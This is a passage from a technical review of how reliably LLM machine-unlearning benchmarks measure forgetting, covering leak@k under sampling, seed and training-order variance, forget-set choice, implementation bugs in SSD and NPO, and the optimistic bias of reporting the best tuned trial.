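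| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE, jailbreak prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Membership inference, Min-K% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, Min-K%++ | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Extraction strength ranks first because it does fairly well on everything. The truth ratio (in a version where higher values mean more knowledge) is the most faithful metric, but it does poorly under relearning. Three of the four membership attacks are about as faithful as extraction strength, but all four do poorly under quantization, which is consistent with the reversals in PrivLeak.

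The gaps in the faithfulness column are too small to reliably order the metrics that score between 0.89 and 0.95. With 30 models in each pool, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04, even if the models are independent. They are not fully independent, because the two checkpoints come from the same training run.

The study also covers only one benchmark and one model, with a billion parameters, and Dorna and colleagues call for tests on more setups and methods. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of thirteen metrics for models that handle both images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first overall. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the most faithful metric but did less well on robustness, much like the truth ratio in Dorna and colleagues' study.

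None of this measures stability across seeds, because Dorna and colleagues varied the data, the learning rate and the length of training, but did not repeat a setting with a new seed. A metric can be robust to quantization and still give quite different values for two unlearning runs. Conversely, if quantization moved GradDiff's PrivLeak from about 87 to −99 with every seed, the score would be repeatable but not robust to quantization. A metric can also be both robust and stable without being useful, as it would be if it always returned 0.5.

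### What one greedy answer hides

ROUGE scores usually come from one greedy answer per question. Suppose a model, when sampled, would give the fact it was meant to forget 49% of the time and a single wrong answer 51% of the time. Greedy decoding produces the wrong answer every time, so the model appears to have forgotten the fact. With another unlearning seed, the percentages might be reversed, and the model would appear to remember it. The greedy score misses the first model's 49% chance of revealing the fact and exaggerates the difference between the two models.

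*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposed measuring the whole distribution of a model's answers instead of a single greedy answer. They sampled 1,024 answers to a single TOFU question and found pairs of methods with the same greedy ROUGE score but very different distributions.

They also derive upper bounds on the chance of a leak. For a yes/no measure of leakage, they count the leaks among n samples and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion. If none of 1,024 answers leaks, they can say with 99% confidence that the chance of a leak in the next answer is below 0.45%. For graded scores such as ROUGE, they take the share of sampled answers above a chosen threshold and add √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where α is the accepted risk of error. With 1,024 samples and α = 0.01, this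 adds about 0.047.

Scholten and colleagues applied the yes/no bound to a Llama-2 model from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. The attempt appeared to have worked when judged by greedy answers, but the bound on leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The bound is an upper limit, so the true leakage rates may be lower.

A leak rate averaged over samples can still hide how much sampling changes a model's behavior. Reisizadeh and colleagues divided TOFU's 400 forget-set questions into the 81% that didn't leak under greedy decoding and the 19% that did. With sampling, the leak rate rose from 0 to 10.7% in the first group and fell from 100% to 62.4% in the second. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate rose only from 19% to 20.5%.

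Switching from greedy decoding to sampling raised average leakage from 8.3% to 16.8% for the retrained reference and from 9.5% to 11.1% for BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO. BLUR-NPO therefore leaked slightly more than the reference under greedy decoding but clearly less under sampling, although neither model had changed.

### Leak@k

Someone who wants a forgotten fact can ask more than once. Reisizadeh and colleagues define leak@k as the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and leaks with probability p, then

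leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Leak@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers leaks, so a leak rate of 1% gives a leak@128 of 0.72. To estimate it, the team samples n = 200 answers per question, counts the leaks, c, and calculates the chance that a random choice of k of these answers contains at least one leak, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). For a single question and a large k, the estimate is noisy, since one leaking answer in 200 raises leak@128 from 0 to 0.64. Averaging over 400 questions removes most of the noise. When the team repeated the evaluation 25 times with new sampling seeds, the standard deviation was 0.0011 at k = 1 and 0.0066 at k = 128. All 25 runs used the same model, so these figures don't include variation from training and unlearning.

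On TOFU, a second language model judged whether each answer implied the true one. The samples came from the model's full, unaltered distribution.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
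| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to forget. But the retrained reference in the second row never saw the forgotten authors and still scores 0.622, presumably by guessing. At k = 128, NPO scores 0.745, only 0.123 above the reference, and BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak less than the reference. RULE, the team's own method, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. Its near-zero score is excellent if the fact must never appear, but too low if the aim is to match a retrained model.

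The number of samples can also change the order of the methods. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO on one attempt, but slightly more often over 128 attempts. However, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that rankings mostly stayed the same across sampling settings.

Those settings affect the score considerably. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with k when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature. Top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach probability p. At 0.2, the top token is often the only one left, so the model behaves almost as it does under greedy decoding.

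On the news half of MUSE, the score is the share of the true answer's words that appear in the response. Between k = 1 and k = 128, it rose from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO, from 0.29 to 0.95 for SimNPO, from 0.12 to 0.79 for BLUR-NPO and from 0.15 to 0.68 for RULE with NPO. Guessing also contributes to these scores. When asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, the retrained reference gave the correct answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples.

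On WMDP's biology questions, RMU's leakage rose with the number of attempts, k, when sampling was highly random. This is weak evidence for multiple-choice answers, because a model guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. Leakage also rose when RMU's model wrote free answers and another model judged them, which is stronger evidence. NPO's model stayed at 26% accuracy for every k and wrote gibberish when asked for free answers. When offered a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", NPO's model chose it 94.2% of the time.

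### Sampling error in multiple-choice accuracy

An accuracy of 26% on four-option questions is close to the 25% expected from guessing. How close depends on the number of questions. If a model has a 25% chance on each of N independent questions, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / N).

For the 4,157 questions that Li and colleagues count in WMDP, this is 0.67 percentage points. Smaller sets give wider intervals:

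| Questions | N | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP, Li and colleagues' count | 4,157 | 0.67 | 23.7% to 26.3% |
| All of WMDP, Dorna and colleagues' count | 3,668 | 0.71 | 23.6% to 26.4% |
| Biology | 1,273 | 1.21 | 22.6% to 27.4% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 2.14 | 20.8% to 29.2% |
| A sample of 200 | 200 | 3.06 | 19.0% to 31.0% |

NPO's 26% on the biology questions is well within the range expected from guessing. The difference between two methods' scores is less certain than either score alone. If both models guess independently, the standard error of the difference on the biology questions is 1.7 percentage points, so scores of 25% and 28% aren't clearly different.

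These intervals describe how much one model's accuracy might have changed if the WMDP team had written a different set of similar questions. They don't cover changes in the seed, which produce a different model. For example, unlearning with one seed might leave a model that answers A almost every time, while another seed leaves one that answers C. Each model's accuracy would then depend on how often its usual letter is correct.

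## Variation from the starting model, the unlearning run and the choice of data to forget

Measuring how much a score changes with the seed requires repeating training and unlearning many times. Lanyon and colleagues did this with image classifiers and, on a smaller scale, with a language model. They also worked out how variation from the training and unlearning seeds combines in an average score.

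### How the two seeds combine

Suppose an experimenter trains I target models, each with its own training seed, and runs the unlearning method J times from each target, with a new unlearning seed every time. The table entry is the average of the I × J scores.

Some targets are easier to unlearn than others. Score number j from target number i can therefore be written as

score = m + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where m is the method's true average, aᵢ is the amount by which target i's own long-run average differs from m, and eᵢⱼ is the luck of one unlearning run. The training variance, σ²_train, is the variance of the a's. The unlearning variance, σ²_unlearn, is the variance of the e's. The seeds are independent, so the variance of a single score is the sum of the two.

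Now average the J runs from one target. The e's differ from run to run and partly cancel, which leaves a variance of σ²_unlearn/J. But aᵢ is the same in all J runs, so averaging doesn't reduce it at all. The average for one target has variance σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J, and averaging over I independent targets divides this by I:

variance of the average = (1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J).

Raising J shrinks only the second term. With a single target, even a million unlearning runs leave the whole of σ²_train.

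In an invented example, a method's score has a standard deviation of 3 points between targets and 4 points between unlearning runs, so a single run has a standard deviation of 5. Averaging ten runs from one target reduces this to 3.3, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 3.0, while averaging one run from each of ten targets reduces it to 1.6. An experimenter with ten runs from one target would also underestimate the error, because the ten scores would have a standard deviation of about 4, giving a standard error of 4/√10, or 1.3, instead of 3.3.

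The intraclass correlation is the training seed's share of the total variance, σ²_train/(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn). The usual practice of repeating only the unlearning is fine at 0, where all targets are interchangeable, but a waste of time at 1, where the unlearning seed makes no difference.

### Seventy-five starting models

For the image experiments, Lanyon and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, from scratch with 75 training seeds on each dataset, then ran each unlearning method on every model with ten unlearning seeds. In the full-class task, the model must forget one whole class of images. In the sub-class task, the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 form 20 broader groups, and the model must forget one of the original classes within a group.

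Three of their methods behave very differently. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forgotten images than for the rest, and it has no random element once a coding error is corrected. UNSIR uses specially trained noise to damage the model's ability to recognize the forgotten class, then repairs the model on retained images. Random Labels gives the forgotten images randomly chosen wrong labels and trains the model on them alongside the retained images.

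The table gives the variances of forget accuracy, the percentage of test images from the forgotten class that the model still classifies correctly. The last column shows how many training seeds, and how many unlearning seeds per training seed, are needed for a 95% confidence interval 2 percentage points wide. All figures are averages over several forgotten classes.

| Task and method | Training variance | Unlearning variance | Intraclass correlation | Seeds for a 2-point interval |
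|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full class, SSD | 455.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1,749 × 1 |
| Full class, UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 0.52 | 184 × 3 |
| Full class, Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.09 | 1 × 2 |
| Sub-class, SSD | 295.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1,134 × 1 |
| Sub-class, UNSIR | 32.2 | 27.7 | 0.48 | 160 × 3 |
| Sub-class, Random Labels | 7.2 | 43.4 | 0.18 | 56 × 5 |

SSD's variance of 455 is a standard deviation of 21 points, and none of this variation would appear in repeated runs from one model. UNSIR's variation comes about equally from the two seeds. Random Labels hardly varies in the full-class task, presumably because it drives accuracy on the forgotten class to zero every time. It does vary in the sub-class task, mostly because of the unlearning seed.

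The seed counts follow from the variance formula. An interval of width W needs

I = (2 × 1.96/W)² × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J)

training seeds, rounded up. For SSD in the full-class task, this is 1.96² × 455.2, or 1,749. Nobody is going to train 1,749 models for one table entry, but few comparisons need an interval that narrow. The number falls with the square of the width, so an interval of 10 points would take about 70 training seeds for SSD and about 8 for UNSIR. The formula also assumes roughly normal scores, which is doubtful for an accuracy close to 0% or 100%.

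The SSD figures are probably worse than they need to be because the team used the settings from the uncorrected code without retuning them for the corrected version. In the full-class task, the uncorrected version had a total forget-accuracy variance of only 0.15, but its accuracy on retained classes had a standard deviation of almost 13 points. The UNSIR results show how much the choice of score matters. Its retain accuracy in the same task had a standard deviation of under 0.4 points, and one training seed was enough for a 1-point interval.

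Earlier work had already found that the starting model matters. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 image-unlearning methods from ten starting models each and found that a method's performance could vary from seed to seed with the same settings and data splits. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, it also ran a membership inference attack on models retrained without the forget set. The attack flagged 10% of the forget-set images as forgotten training data with all ten seeds, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected from coin tosses. It flagged around 60% to 65% with at least five seeds, which is what coin tosses would give. Some images evidently look like training data whichever seed produced the model, so a new seed changes some results and leaves others much the same.

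Lanyon and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a search-ranking task, where ten clients train a ranking model together and unlearning removes the influence of malicious ones. They compared ten unlearning runs from one trained model with one run from each of ten models, and the results varied markedly more across the ten models.

### Five starting models on TOFU

The language-model experiment is much smaller. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU with five training seeds, following the recipe for OpenUnlearning's published target model. They then ran every OpenUnlearning method once on each of the five models, using forget01, the split with two authors. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the results spanned nearly the full range of both forget quality and model utility.

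The spread in forget quality is less dramatic than it sounds, because with only 40 questions, a moderate change in the model can move a method's score across most of the scale. The spread in model utility, which ranges from a working model to a broken one, is harder to explain because utility isn't measured on those questions. Gradient ascent breaks any model if it runs long enough, and small differences between target models may determine whether they collapse before the fixed stopping point.

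This experiment can't give an intraclass correlation. It has only one unlearning run per target, so training and unlearning variation can't be separated in the spread between the five results. A second unlearning run from each target would have been enough for a rough estimate. The size of the spread is also uncertain, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. That is the interval even if the scores are normally distributed, and forget quality scores certainly aren't.

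There is good evidence that LLM unlearning results from a single target can be misleading, but it doesn't show whether the target or the unlearning run causes more of the variation. The image results can't settle this, because the correlation there ranges from 0.09 to 1.00 depending on the method and task.

### Dividing a fixed amount of computing

Training a target usually takes longer than unlearning from it, so it can make sense to unlearn more than once from each. Lanyon and colleagues give a rule for the best split. Let c_train be the cost of training one target, c_unlearn the cost of one unlearning run with its evaluation, and C the budget. Ignoring rounding, the experimenter can afford I = C/(c_train + J × c_unlearn) targets. Putting this into the variance formula gives

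variance of the average = (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J) × (c_train + J × c_unlearn)/C.

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on J. One, σ²_train × c_unlearn × J, grows with J, and the other, σ²_unlearn × c_train/J, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

J = √[(σ²_unlearn/σ²_train) × (c_train/c_unlearn)].

The rule is to round this up and then train as many targets as the budget allows.

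Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.5, training takes 10 minutes, unlearning takes 5, and 120 minutes are available. The two variances are equal, so J is √2, which we round up to 2. Training a target and unlearning it twice takes 20 minutes, so there is time for six targets. The last column below compares the variance of the average with that of a single run.

| Targets (I) | Unlearning runs from each (J) | Minutes used | Variance, single run = 1 |
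|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 120 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 3 | 100 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 2 | 120 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 120 | 0.125 |

Using the whole budget on one target leaves a variance four times as large as either of the best two options. Those two tie because the exact optimum, √2 runs per target, lies between one and two. The six-target plan has the advantage of letting the experimenter estimate the two variances separately. However, the rule requires knowing the intraclass correlation in advance, and for LLM methods someone would have to estimate that from a pilot experiment.

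### Training history

Changing the training seed shuffles examples within one round of training. Deployed models go through several rounds on different datasets, and *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* tests the effect of changing the order of those rounds. The experimenters fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen base models, from about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, math problems, and polite refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, and the other three datasets kept their order. The experimenters then applied the same unlearning procedure to each resulting model to remove the refusals.

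For Llama-3.2-1B, the average log-probability of refusing fell by these amounts after one pass of unlearning:

| Position of the refusals in training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 1.93 | 1.05 |
| Second | 5.34 | 0.66 | 1.47 |
| Third | 6.35 | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| Last | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

All four models had seen the same data, but gradient ascent had over forty times as much effect on the first as on the last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of base model and method, forgetting was slowest for the model that had learned the refusals last, which the experimenters call the recency effect. The ranking of the methods also changed with training order. NPO removed more than SimNPO when the refusals came first and less in the other three cases, and SimNPO overtook gradient ascent when they came last. Removing more was not necessarily better, since fast forgetting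 often came with more damage to other abilities. For the two largest models, the change in accuracy on the GSM8K math test differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

Models could differ in what they forgot as well as how much. In a separate test, six copies of Llama-3.2-3B learned two wordings of an unsafe answer and a refusal to each of 40 prompts, each copy in a different order. Gradient ascent then targeted one of the unsafe wordings. The other unsafe wording also became less likely in the two models that had learned the target wording first. In the other four, only the target wording became less likely, so those models could still give the same unsafe answer in other words.

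The paper's theoretical argument explains why such differences grow. It uses linear regression with more parameters than data points, where the algebra is exact. Take two models trained on the same data in different orders, and apply gradient ascent to both with the same forget set. At each step, every model moves by an amount that depends on its current error on the forget examples. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the correct answers, and what remains depends only on the gap between the two sets of weights. Along each direction in which the forget examples constrain the weights,

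gap after t steps = (1 + λ)^t × gap at the start,

where λ is a positive number that increases with the step size. If λ is 0.05, the gap is 11 times as large after 50 steps. The models' predictions diverge exponentially too, so after enough steps at most one of them can be close to any single retrained model. A method that looks only at the forget set and knows nothing of a model's history therefore can't match retraining for every model it might start from.

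The algebra multiplies the first gap whatever its source, so it would also multiply a gap left by a different training seed. Each unlearning seed adds further small differences during the run. This is consistent with the widening confidence intervals in the four-seed check on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which tested whether the effect of history was noise. If other methods behave the same way, the spread across seeds measured after one epoch will understate the spread in a result reported after ten.

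There are two reasons for caution in applying this to benchmark tables. First, the theorem covers gradient ascent in a linear model, and neither it nor the experiments cover methods that also train on retained data, as GradDiff and most benchmark versions of NPO do. Training on retained data might pull diverging models back together. Second, the seed check covered only one of the five base models for the main comparison, because the four-stage training takes about two hours on four H100 GPUs for a 1B model and a day for a 14B one. But the recency effect is large and appears in both model families, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When researchers all download the same target model, their rankings may partly reflect that model's training history.

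### Which people or passages to forget

Seeds and training order change the model, and the data to forget can change too. Averaging over seeds on TOFU's fixed forget10 split improves the estimate of a method's score only for the 20 authors in that split.

*SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) ran image-unlearning methods with ten seeds on photographs of celebrities. When the task was to forget a whole person, Random Labels matched the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten class, with no spread across seeds. When the task was to forget a random 0.1% of the images, the same method on ResNet-18 fell short of the retrained model by 49 points on average, with a standard deviation of 34. SSD on a larger model had a standard deviation of 38.

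In this experiment one seed set the initial weights, the data order, the choice of images to forget and the randomness in the unlearning, so the spread mixes all four. The choice of images could account for some of it, since 0.1% of the data is about 18 photographs and each one changes accuracy on that set by more than 5 points. But accuracy on the retained task also varied by 15 points or more for every method on ResNet-18, and swapping 18 images out of some 17,500 could hardly do that alone. Separating the sources would take independent seeds for each stage, an option Andreou and colleagues built into their software but didn't use here.

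A cleaner test is to change the forget set deliberately. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the Enron emails, a public collection of corporate messages. The area codes of phone numbers in the emails range from very common to very rare, with Houston's 713 appearing 135,307 times and Allentown's 484 once. A randomly drawn forget set will almost never include a rare code.

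The team compared three forget sets of equal size. One was a random draw. For the second, they took the same emails and replaced only the area code with the rarest one, then trained a new target on the altered data. The third consisted of real emails with the rarest codes. They measured privacy leakage with the formula for MUSE's PrivLeak, without the factor of 100 and with the sign reversed, so that positive values here mean too little forgetting. These are the results for GPT-2 with the Min-K% attack:

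| Method | Random emails | Same emails, rare area code | Emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| EUk | 0.092 | 0.215 | 0.223 |

(SCRUB pushes the model's outputs away from the original's on the forget set and holds them close elsewhere, Langevin unlearning continues training on retained data with added noise, and EUk retrains only the last few layers.)

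Every method leaks more in the second column than in the first, although the emails differ only in three digits. Most of this excess existed before unlearning began, because the model had memorized the unusual emails more strongly. Langevin unlearning removes more leakage from the rare-code emails than from the random ones (0.26 against 0.14) but still leaves more behind. Wei and colleagues found leakage at least 20% higher for the minority data in most of their combinations of method, attack, dataset and model. One exception is gradient ascent on Llama-2 7B, which overshot so far that it scored −0.63 on the random emails and −0.52 on those with rare codes, making the minority look slightly better protected.

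The forget set can also affect the ranking. EUk leaks least in the first two columns and gradient ascent in the third. That reversal is weak evidence because each GPT-2 forget set has only 100 emails. At that size, an attack's AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, or roughly 0.06 on the leakage scale before any errors cancel. The difference in leakage between random and rare-code emails is much larger for most methods and recurs across datasets and attacks.

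The ranking of methods was more stable on TOFU itself. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) replaced the default forget10 set with an easier or a harder one. They chose the questions by tracing which internal connections the model used to answer each one and comparing these with the connections used for known easy and hard examples. Their efficacy score is 100 minus the model's score on the forget set after unlearning, so a higher score means more forgetting.

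| Method | Easy set | Default set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |

The average is 14.1 points lower on the hard set than on the default set, and 3.3 points higher on the easy set. The four methods rank in the same order on all three sets, but the gaps between them change. NPO leads GradDiff by 10.6 points on the default set and by 2.5 on the hard set, while the lead of UNDIAL (another unlearning method) over SimNPO grows from 2.8 points to 10. A paper introducing UNDIAL could report a negligible gain or a large one, depending on which 400 questions it used.

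How often the model saw a fact also matters. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on invented biographies, showing some people's biographies ten times as often as others', and found the frequent facts harder to remove. A fact repeated in many forms is harder to erase because the model has many ways to reach it. This is compatible with the Enron study, which measured how easily an attacker can tell that the model saw a particular email. An email with a rare area code is easier to detect because it stands out as an individual training example.

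The frequency effect also depended on how Krishnan and colleagues tested the models. After gradient ascent on one of these models, accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both frequent and infrequent people. But when the model had to complete a biography, it remained about 20 points more accurate on frequent people than on infrequent ones. They ran these experiments with three seeds and saw similar results across model sizes and with SimNPO. They found the same pattern for real facts, such as capital cities, in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo.

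*Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that unlearning becomes less stable and overall performance drops when a TOFU forget set includes facts the model never learned. Real deletion requests could easily include such facts, because the people making them can't see what the model has memorized.

Changing the forget set also changes the retrained reference. In an image-classification test in *Challenging Forgets* (2024), a model retrained without a random forget set misclassified 5.56% of the images in that set. When the forget set was chosen to be as hard as possible to unlearn, the retrained model misclassified none of it, presumably because it could learn everything it needed from the remaining images. CF-k, which only continues training the last few layers on retained data, still classified the forget set almost perfectly in both cases. Its error rate was therefore 5.55 points away from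 the reference on the random set and matched it exactly on the hard one. In the Enron experiments, CF-k left leakage almost unchanged, so its perfect match on the hard images may mean only that there was little for it to change.

Cheng and colleagues and Wei and colleagues deliberately chose unusual forget sets, so the score differences they report are larger than would be typical between two random draws of 20 TOFU authors. Measuring the typical variation would require drawing several forget sets at random and retraining a reference model for each, with enough seeds per set to separate the effect of the forget set from that of the seed.

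## Differences in code, hardware and tuning

Two runs can give different results even when they share the starting model, the forget set and both seeds. According to OpenUnlearning's reproducibility page, this can happen when someone changes how GPUs share the training work, for instance by using one GPU instead of two, even if the effective hyperparameters (chosen settings such as the learning rate and batch size) stay the same.

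### The same settings on different machines

The page's description leaves the batch size unclear. It lists two GPUs, 8 examples per GPU and 4 steps of gradient accumulation, meaning the code adds up gradients from 4 small groups of examples before it updates the weights. It gives a total of 32 examples per update, but these settings would give 32 on one GPU and 64 on two. On forget10, ten passes through the 400 questions take about 125 updates at a batch size of 32 and about half as many at 64.

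Splitting a batch into smaller groups and accumulating their gradients can change the training loss, even when the total batch size is the same. Suppose one group has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 300 with an average loss of 1. The average over all tokens is 1.25, but code that averages within each group and then across groups gets 1.5, because it gives extra weight to tokens in the group with fewer of them. Block and colleagues trained their own T3-Unlearning and one other method on 32 examples at a time, and the remaining methods on four groups of 8, which is also a batch size of 32. Running one baseline both ways would show whether the difference affects its score.

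The number of GPUs also affects which examples share a batch. In code that draws a random retain example for each forget example, it can also change which retain example each forget example is paired with.

Rounding adds smaller differences. Dorna and colleagues train in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. In this format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. GPUs usually keep running totals at higher precision, which makes the errors much smaller, but the result still depends on the order of addition.

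That order can vary from run to run. In their image experiments, Lanyon and colleagues seeded every random number generator but did not switch on deterministic GPU operations. They list four operations whose gradients could therefore vary: convolutions, pooling, the cross-entropy loss and linear layers. Language models rely heavily on the last two. The variation affects only the gradients, so scoring a finished classifier twice gives the same accuracy.

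This noise seems negligible for a method that changes the weights only once. The corrected version of SSD computes gradients with these operations, yet its accuracy didn't vary across unlearning seeds. Small differences have time to grow in a run with a hundred or more updates, as they do in the linear model of gradient ascent. In such runs, changing the hardware may have much the same effect as changing the unlearning seed.

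### When the code departs from the paper

MUSE's code for NPO doesn't match the original NPO paper, and SimNPO's code inherited the mismatch. OpenUnlearning restored the original formula for all its datasets. On the news half of MUSE, its results agree with earlier ones for GradDiff but not for NPO. Its PrivLeak for GradDiff is 93.2, between the 108.1 in the MUSE paper and the 87.1 in *Catastrophic Failure*. For NPO with retain-set training, OpenUnlearning reports a PrivLeak of −86.0, while both earlier papers report values above 105. Its NPO run barely moved from the target model's −99.8, while the other two went far past the retrained reference. The formula may not be the only cause, because the runs may also differ in length and other settings.

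Reimplementing a method from its paper instead of its code can also introduce errors. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints a SimNPO loss that, taken literally, falls as the forget-set answers become more probable, so minimizing it would reinforce the answers the model is meant to forget. The paper's experiments presumably used the correct version.

The error in SSD's reference code is easier to trace. SSD measures how important each weight is by the size of the loss gradient. If gᵢ(x) is the gradient for weight i on example x, the importance of that weight for a dataset D should be

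Fᵢ(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ gᵢ(x)²,

where the sum runs over all examples in D. The published code instead computed

F̃ᵢ(D) = (1/K) × Σₖ [average of gᵢ(x) over batch k]²,

where K is the number of batches. It averaged before squaring, so positive and negative gradients in the same batch cancelled.

Suppose the gradients for one weight on four images are 2, −2, 1 and −1. The correct importance is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. With batches of two, the code's answer depends on the shuffle:

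| Batches | Batch averages | Computed importance |
|---|---|---|
| {2, −2} and {1, −1} | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| {2, −1} and {−2, 1} | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 |
| {2, 1} and {−2, −1} | 1.5 and −1.5 | 2.25 |

The computed importance is too low in every row, and it changes with the unlearning seed, which sets the shuffle. SSD shrinks a weight when the ratio of its importance for the forget set to its importance for the retain set exceeds a threshold. Cancellation may be stronger in one set than in the other, so the error can raise or lower this ratio.

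Lanyon and colleagues corrected the code for SSD and for LFSSD, a variant that rescales the ratios within each layer. They report that the corrected versions come closer to retrained models. The effect on stability is mixed, as the total variances across both seeds show:

| Method and task | Forget accuracy, original code | Forget accuracy, corrected | Retain accuracy, original code | Retain accuracy, corrected |
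|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, full class | 0.15 | 455 | 160 | 93 |
| SSD, sub-class | 6.9 | 295 | 24 | 0.6 |
| LFSSD, full class | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0.06 |
| LFSSD, sub-class | 0.08 | 44 | 11 | 0.12 |

Retain accuracy became more stable in all four cases, while forget accuracy became much less stable in three. The team didn't retune the corrected code, so neither version shows the published method's best performance.

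### SimNPO at default settings and after tuning

A method's reported performance can depend heavily on its settings. With the default settings used on OpenUnlearning's reproducibility page, SimNPO's forget quality on forget10 is 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁹⁸ for Llama-2-7B and 2.47 × 10⁻²⁰³ for Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores correspond to a distance D of about 0.95, close to the maximum. Yet SimNPO ranks first in Dorna and colleagues' comparison of eight tuned methods.

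The Llama-2-7B score and that ranking differ in model, settings and metric. The Llama-3.2-1B score uses the same model as the ranking, but the settings and metric still differ. The contrast shows that a single table entry can't characterize a method, but it doesn't measure the effect of tuning alone, because more than the tuning differs.

In a closer comparison, using the same metric and split, SimNPO's mean D was 0.066 across Block and colleagues' five runs on Llama-3.1-8B, after a search over settings. Most of the drop from 0.95 probably comes from the settings, since the default distance was about the same for two quite different Llama models. The listed settings for the default run weight forgetting and retention equally. Dorna and colleagues seem to have tried forgetting weights of only 0.125 and 0.25 in their SimNPO search, but this is partly a guess because their paper lists two sets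 of values for one symbol. The default forgetting weight would then be four to eight times as large as those, which would explain why the default run overshot.

Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 trials per method because tuning can greatly improve even simple baselines. They cite *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) for this point. The settings they list give 27 combinations for five of the methods, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 for GradDiff and IdkNLL, which trains the model to answer "I don't know".

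Similar tuning budgets don't ensure equally good tuning, because some methods are harder to tune. On the news half of MUSE, *Unilogit* (2025) reports that the trade-off between forgetting and retention changes smoothly with the learning rate for its own method, but unevenly for NPO and UNDIAL. NPO also needed changes to the number of epochs. Seed noise can also make the trade-off look uneven, unless each point averages several runs.

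The range of settings that experimenters search can also affect a method's final rank. SimNPO ranks only sixth by the score that Dorna and colleagues used for tuning, the harmonic mean of memorization and utility. Its chosen setting had full utility and a memorization score of 0.32, almost the same as the retrained reference's 0.31. Any setting that forgot more at full utility would have been chosen instead, so SimNPO's range presumably contained none. A wider range might have included one, and SimNPO might then have forgotten too much and lost its good privacy score.

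### Why the best of many trials looks too good

Suppose an experimenter tries several settings that are all equally good, so that only luck separates their scores, and reports the best one. If the scores are normally distributed, the reported score will on average be too high by this many seed standard deviations:

| Trials | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 2.00 |

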